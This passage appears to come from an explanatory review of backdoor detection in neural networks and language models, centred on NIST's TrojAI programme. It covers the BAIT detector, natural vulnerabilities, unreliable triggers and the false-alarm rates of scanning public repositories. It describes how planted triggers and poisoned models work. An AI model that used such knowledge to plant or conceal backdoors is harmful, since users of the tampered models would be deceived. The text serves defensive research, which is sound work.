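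BAIT, the winning method from Purdue, shows why both can be true. It searches for the attacker's response and ignores the trigger. If a backdoor makes a model answer "Michael! He is the best!", the model has learned those words as a fixed sequence. When the defender gives it an ordinary prompt and starts its answer with "Michael", the model assigns a high probability to each following word, whatever the prompt. BAIT tries every entry in the vocabulary as the first word, averages the probabilities over several prompts, and flags the model if it finds a sequence in which each word is likely given the words before it.

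BAIT, which needs no proxy models, had an average AUC of 0.98 across 125 language models, while five adapted search methods averaged 0.61. The 125 included three OpenAI-hosted models that the researchers fine-tuned through OpenAI's service. BAIT also had a perfect score on its first attempt at a revised version of the TrojAI round.

But the hidden set for that round had only 12 models, and BAIT relies on the backdoor producing a fixed response. There is no single sentence to find if a backdoor makes a model subtly biased or inserts a different security flaw into each program the model writes. Reese and colleagues also expect triggers based on abstract ideas or on the course of a conversation, which a search through possible phrases has little chance of finding. The programme did not cover reasoning models or agents that use tools, and its largest models had nine billion weights.

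### Weaknesses that nobody planted

A clean model can also have something very similar to a trigger. If most pictures of cows in the training data show grass, a network may learn to treat grass as a sign of a cow. Reese and colleagues give the example of a classifier for aerial photographs that associates football pitches with schools. Someone who wanted to hide a military base from it could build a pitch on the base.

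They call such weaknesses natural Trojans, or natural vulnerabilities, since "Trojan" implies intentional harm. To look for them, the test team took every team's best submission in each round and listed the clean models that at least half of the teams had misclassified. Over the first 12 rounds, this list included 126 of 1,730 clean test models, or 7.3%. The share varied from 14% in rounds 1 and 5 to 1% in round 11.

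Shared mistakes like these suggest that something about the models was misleading, but the cause is unclear. In round 4, the misclassified clean models tended to have stronger adversarial training than the others. In round 5, half of the 36 came from one of the 11 datasets, a set of grocery reviews. Many other clean models with the same settings were classified correctly. The adversarial training result is also puzzling because the Purdue team had found that natural triggers were common in round 2, whose models had no such training.

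In a more direct test, the team tried to find triggers in clean models from round 11. It optimised a patch for each clean model, and then for each backdoored one, to make the model give traffic signs one particular wrong label. Large patches worked well on both groups, mainly because the network treated the patch as the main sign. Patches the size of TrojAI's real triggers, covering 5–15% of the sign, were usually less reliable.

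Some of these small patches succeeded more than 80% of the time on backdoored models, and in many of those cases the search had rediscovered the planted trigger. When the search began from a class that had a planted trigger, 73% of these patches produced the same wrong label as the trigger. With such cases excluded, the patches had similar success rates on clean and backdoored models. No small patch on a sign then succeeded more than 80% of the time, while the planted triggers worked almost every time.

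The team concluded that natural vulnerabilities were not distorting the programme's scores. That may be true of round 11, but that round had the fewest shared false alarms, with one misclassified clean model out of 108. The same test on round 1 or round 5 would have been more informative.

A further study measured natural vulnerabilities without patches. The researchers trained a classifier on satellite images of about 60 kinds of site and compared its error rates under different conditions. If $p$ and $p'$ are the error rates on $n$ and $n'$ images of the same class, and $p^*$ is the rate for both groups together, the score is

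$$z = \frac{p - p'}{\sqrt{p^*(1-p^*)\left(\frac{1}{n}+\frac{1}{n'}\right)}}.$$

For military facilities, images taken between 8:00 and 9:00 differed from the rest by a score of 14.3 in absolute value; scores above about 2 normally count as significant. The researchers picked the most extreme of many possible time windows, which exaggerates the score, though probably not enough to explain a value this large. They did not check whether models with high scores trigger more false alarms.

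There is even less evidence on language models. Reese and colleagues include a chapter on natural Trojans in these models, but the experiments in it are on planted backdoors. They found that a poisoned Llama 2 model assigned much more attention to its trigger word than to most other words in the prompt.

Proxy models are labelled by whether their maker planted a backdoor, so a model labelled clean can still have a natural vulnerability. Suppose a clean model has a natural patch that works 60% of the time, and a backdoored model has a planted trigger that works 50% of the time. Flagging the clean model counts as a false alarm and lowers the AUC, even though an attacker who found the patch could do more harm with it than with the trigger. The usual labels suit a defender who wants to know whether somebody tampered with a model, but judging whether a model is safe to use requires measuring its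 vulnerability, whatever the origin.

### Backdoors that work only some of the time

The triggers planted in TrojAI were unusually reliable, but many attackers don't need that reliability. If a trigger works 30% of the time and each attempt is independent, an attacker who can try ten times succeeds at least once with probability $1 - 0.7^{10} \approx 0.97$. A weaker backdoor may also need fewer poisoned examples and leave a fainter trace.

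The test team examined this using models that NIST had trained but left out of the official rounds. For question answering, it chose models that worked well on clean text but scored below 0.75 on the attacker's task. Most scored between 0.1 and 0.4. It then ran every detector submitted up to March 2024 on these models and the clean models from the original test. The median drop in AUC was less than 0.05. Detectors that scored high on reliable backdoors did not lose noticeably more than the others.

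The result was different for language models. The team collected 12 models in which every trigger had a success rate below 95% and ran the best detector from each research team on them. Four of these detectors had an AUC of 1.0 in the original test, but their results on the weaker backdoors varied widely, and the worst was close to chance.

Neither experiment is conclusive. NIST warns that the unreleased models may be poorly trained, and the clean models in the question-answering test came from the official set. Some detectors may have responded to any resulting difference in quality, which would hide a loss of sensitivity to the backdoor. The language-model test was very small, and it counted a trigger that works 90% of the time as weak. Still, a perfect score on reliable backdoors clearly does not guarantee the same score on less reliable ones.

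### Models in public use

The next step would be to test detectors on backdoored models that attackers have released, but Reese and colleagues document no such model with a hidden trigger, and so no case in which a proxy-trained detector caught one. They write that TrojAI detection methods, tried on models from public repositories, have not identified coordinated attacks on widely deployed systems. Their summary doesn't give the number of models checked or flagged, so we can't tell from it how many backdoors the detectors might have missed.

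None of the incidents they do list involves a model that behaves normally until it meets a secret trigger. PoisonGPT was a 2023 demonstration in which researchers showed how a misleadingly similar name could trick people into downloading a tampered language model. Attackers have put models on Hugging Face that run malicious code, like those in the scan that Düzgün described, but ordinary malware scanning is the right defence against these. Spammers have gradually shifted what Gmail's filter accepts by feeding it misleading examples. According to press reports, an intern at ByteDance sabotaged the training of the company's models by altering code.

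Security researchers have also shown that such a model could end up in use. The firm Wiz found weaknesses in SAP's and Hugging Face's systems that gave it access to customers' private models. An intruder could also have used the weaknesses at Hugging Face to modify models. The lack of known cases may mean that attackers have easier options, or that nobody has noticed the backdoors.

Researchers need real backdoored models to measure how often a detector catches real backdoors, but they can estimate its false-alarm rate using public repositories, which contain millions of models, almost all of them presumably clean.

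### Why most flags would be wrong

Suppose a repository has 100,000 models, of which 100 are backdoored. A detector that catches 95% of backdoored models and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones produces

$$0.95 \times 100 = 95 \text{ true flags} \quad\text{and}\quad 0.05 \times 99{,}900 = 4{,}995 \text{ false flags.}$$

Only 95 of the 5,090 flags are correct, or about one in 54. If half the models were backdoored, as in TrojAI's test sets, 95% of the detector's flags would be correct with the same error rates.

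In general, if a share $\pi$ of the models are backdoored, the detection rate is $d$ and the false-alarm rate is $a$, the share of flags that are correct is

$$\frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1-\pi)a}.$$

If detection stayed at 95%, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.095% for half the flags in the repository to be correct. Yu and colleagues' DFBScanner wrongly flagged 0.95% of clean models in their tests, ten times that rate. The true share of backdoored models, $\pi$, is also unknown. If only ten of the 100,000 models were backdoored, about one flag in 527 would be correct at a 5% false-alarm rate.

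A flag still raises the chance that a model is backdoored from one in 1,000 to one in 54, while a pass lowers it to about one in 19,000. These figures assume that the detector catches 95% of real attacks, but nobody has been able to measure that rate.

Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but misses more backdoors, and AUC alone doesn't determine how many. Suppose the scores of clean and backdoored models follow normal distributions with the same spread, and the AUC is 0.95. The table compares three thresholds on the same repository.

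| False-alarm rate | Backdoored models caught, of 100 | Clean models flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 75 | 4,995 | 1.5% |
| 1% | 50 | 999 | 4.8% |
| 0.1% | 22 | 100 | 18% |

Here, a detector with an AUC of 0.95 misses most of the backdoors when its threshold is strict enough for even a fifth of its flags to be correct, although the same AUC would look respectable in any of the tests in earlier sections. Detector papers should therefore also report the detection rate at a false-alarm rate of 1% or lower.

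### Setting the threshold on public models

Clean proxies are poorly suited to setting the threshold because they share a training recipe that other people's models weren't built with. It is better to score a large sample of public models that weren't used to train the detector and set the threshold near the top of their scores.

With $n$ such models, the defender can set the threshold at the $k$-th highest score. If the next clean model comes from the same population and no scores are tied, it has a $k/(n+1)$ chance of scoring above the threshold. With 999 models and a false-alarm target of 1%, the threshold is the tenth-highest score. With a target of 0.1%, it is the highest score, so a larger sample would be much safer because a single odd model would otherwise determine the threshold.

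Checking a claimed false-alarm rate also takes many models. If a detector flags none of $n$ clean models, the 95% upper confidence bound on its false-alarm rate is about $3/n$. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% therefore takes about 3,000 clean models with no false alarms. The largest TrojAI test set in the first 12 rounds had 252 clean models, so a detector with no false alarms on it could still have a rate as high as about 1.2%.

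The sample has to resemble the models the defender will check. A threshold for image classifiers may be wrong for language-model adapters, and earlier sections described scores that shifted with architecture or adapter rank. Each major type of model needs its own sample and threshold. A hundred fine-tuned versions of one base model give much less information than a hundred independent models, so the defender should limit how many models come from the same source.

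No one can guarantee that the public models are clean. If one in 1,000 were backdoored, a sample of 999 would contain about one, which would make little difference to a threshold set at the tenth-highest score. An attacker who knew about the sample could raise the threshold more by uploading many high-scoring models. Taking only a few models from each publisher and examining the highest scorers by hand makes this harder.

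The defender must then test the detector at the chosen threshold on models known to be backdoored, including some from attack families that were absent from its training. If the detector catches only 20% of these models, a pass is very weak evidence that a model is clean.

### What to do with a flag

With so many false alarms, a flag should lead to an investigation. The easiest checks come first: whether the file matches the publisher's official release, whether it contains executable malware, and whether the publisher can supply training records.

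A second detector can then reduce the number of suspects. Suppose it catches 90% of backdoored models and wrongly flags 2% of clean ones, and that its errors are independent of the first detector's. About 86 of the 95 true flags in the example and 100 of the 4,995 false ones would remain, so nearly half of the remaining flags would be correct.

Real detectors' errors are unlikely to be independent, given how many clean TrojAI models misled at least half of the teams. But the errors don't overlap completely. In round 3, the test team combined the scores of 17 detectors from three research teams and obtained a cross-entropy of 0.148 on the holdout models, compared with 0.233 for the best result from any single team's detectors. Five detectors chosen from all three teams did almost as well in combination as all 17. These combinations were also trained on labelled TrojAI models, so their advantage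 may not carry over fully to public models.

For the remaining suspect models, the defender can use trigger inversion to search for a pattern that activates a backdoor. Any pattern this produces should be tested on fresh inputs, both on the suspect and on clean models trained separately for the same task. A pattern that works on all the models is probably a natural feature of the task. One that works nearly every time on the suspect but rarely on the clean models is strong evidence of a planted backdoor. If the results fall between these two cases, the pattern's origin may remain unclear, because natural patterns and weak backdoors can have similar success rates.

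The Purdue team's Ex-Ray recognises natural triggers another way, by checking whether a candidate trigger merely supplies features that normally distinguish the two classes. For example, if two people in a face-recognition system differ only in their noses, a trigger that turns one into the other by changing the nose is natural. Adding this check to an existing scanner, ABS, raised its accuracy by 17–41%.

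If the doubt remains, the right response depends on who has the flagged model. A buyer can usually choose another model, so even a false alarm does little harm. A repository can't delete thousands of harmless models, but it can hold back the most suspicious ones while it investigates. Repair is a possible compromise, though Reese and colleagues warn that it can leave part of a backdoor in place and usually reduces accuracy somewhat. Repairing every flagged model in the example would degrade 4,995 clean models to treat 95 backdoored ones.
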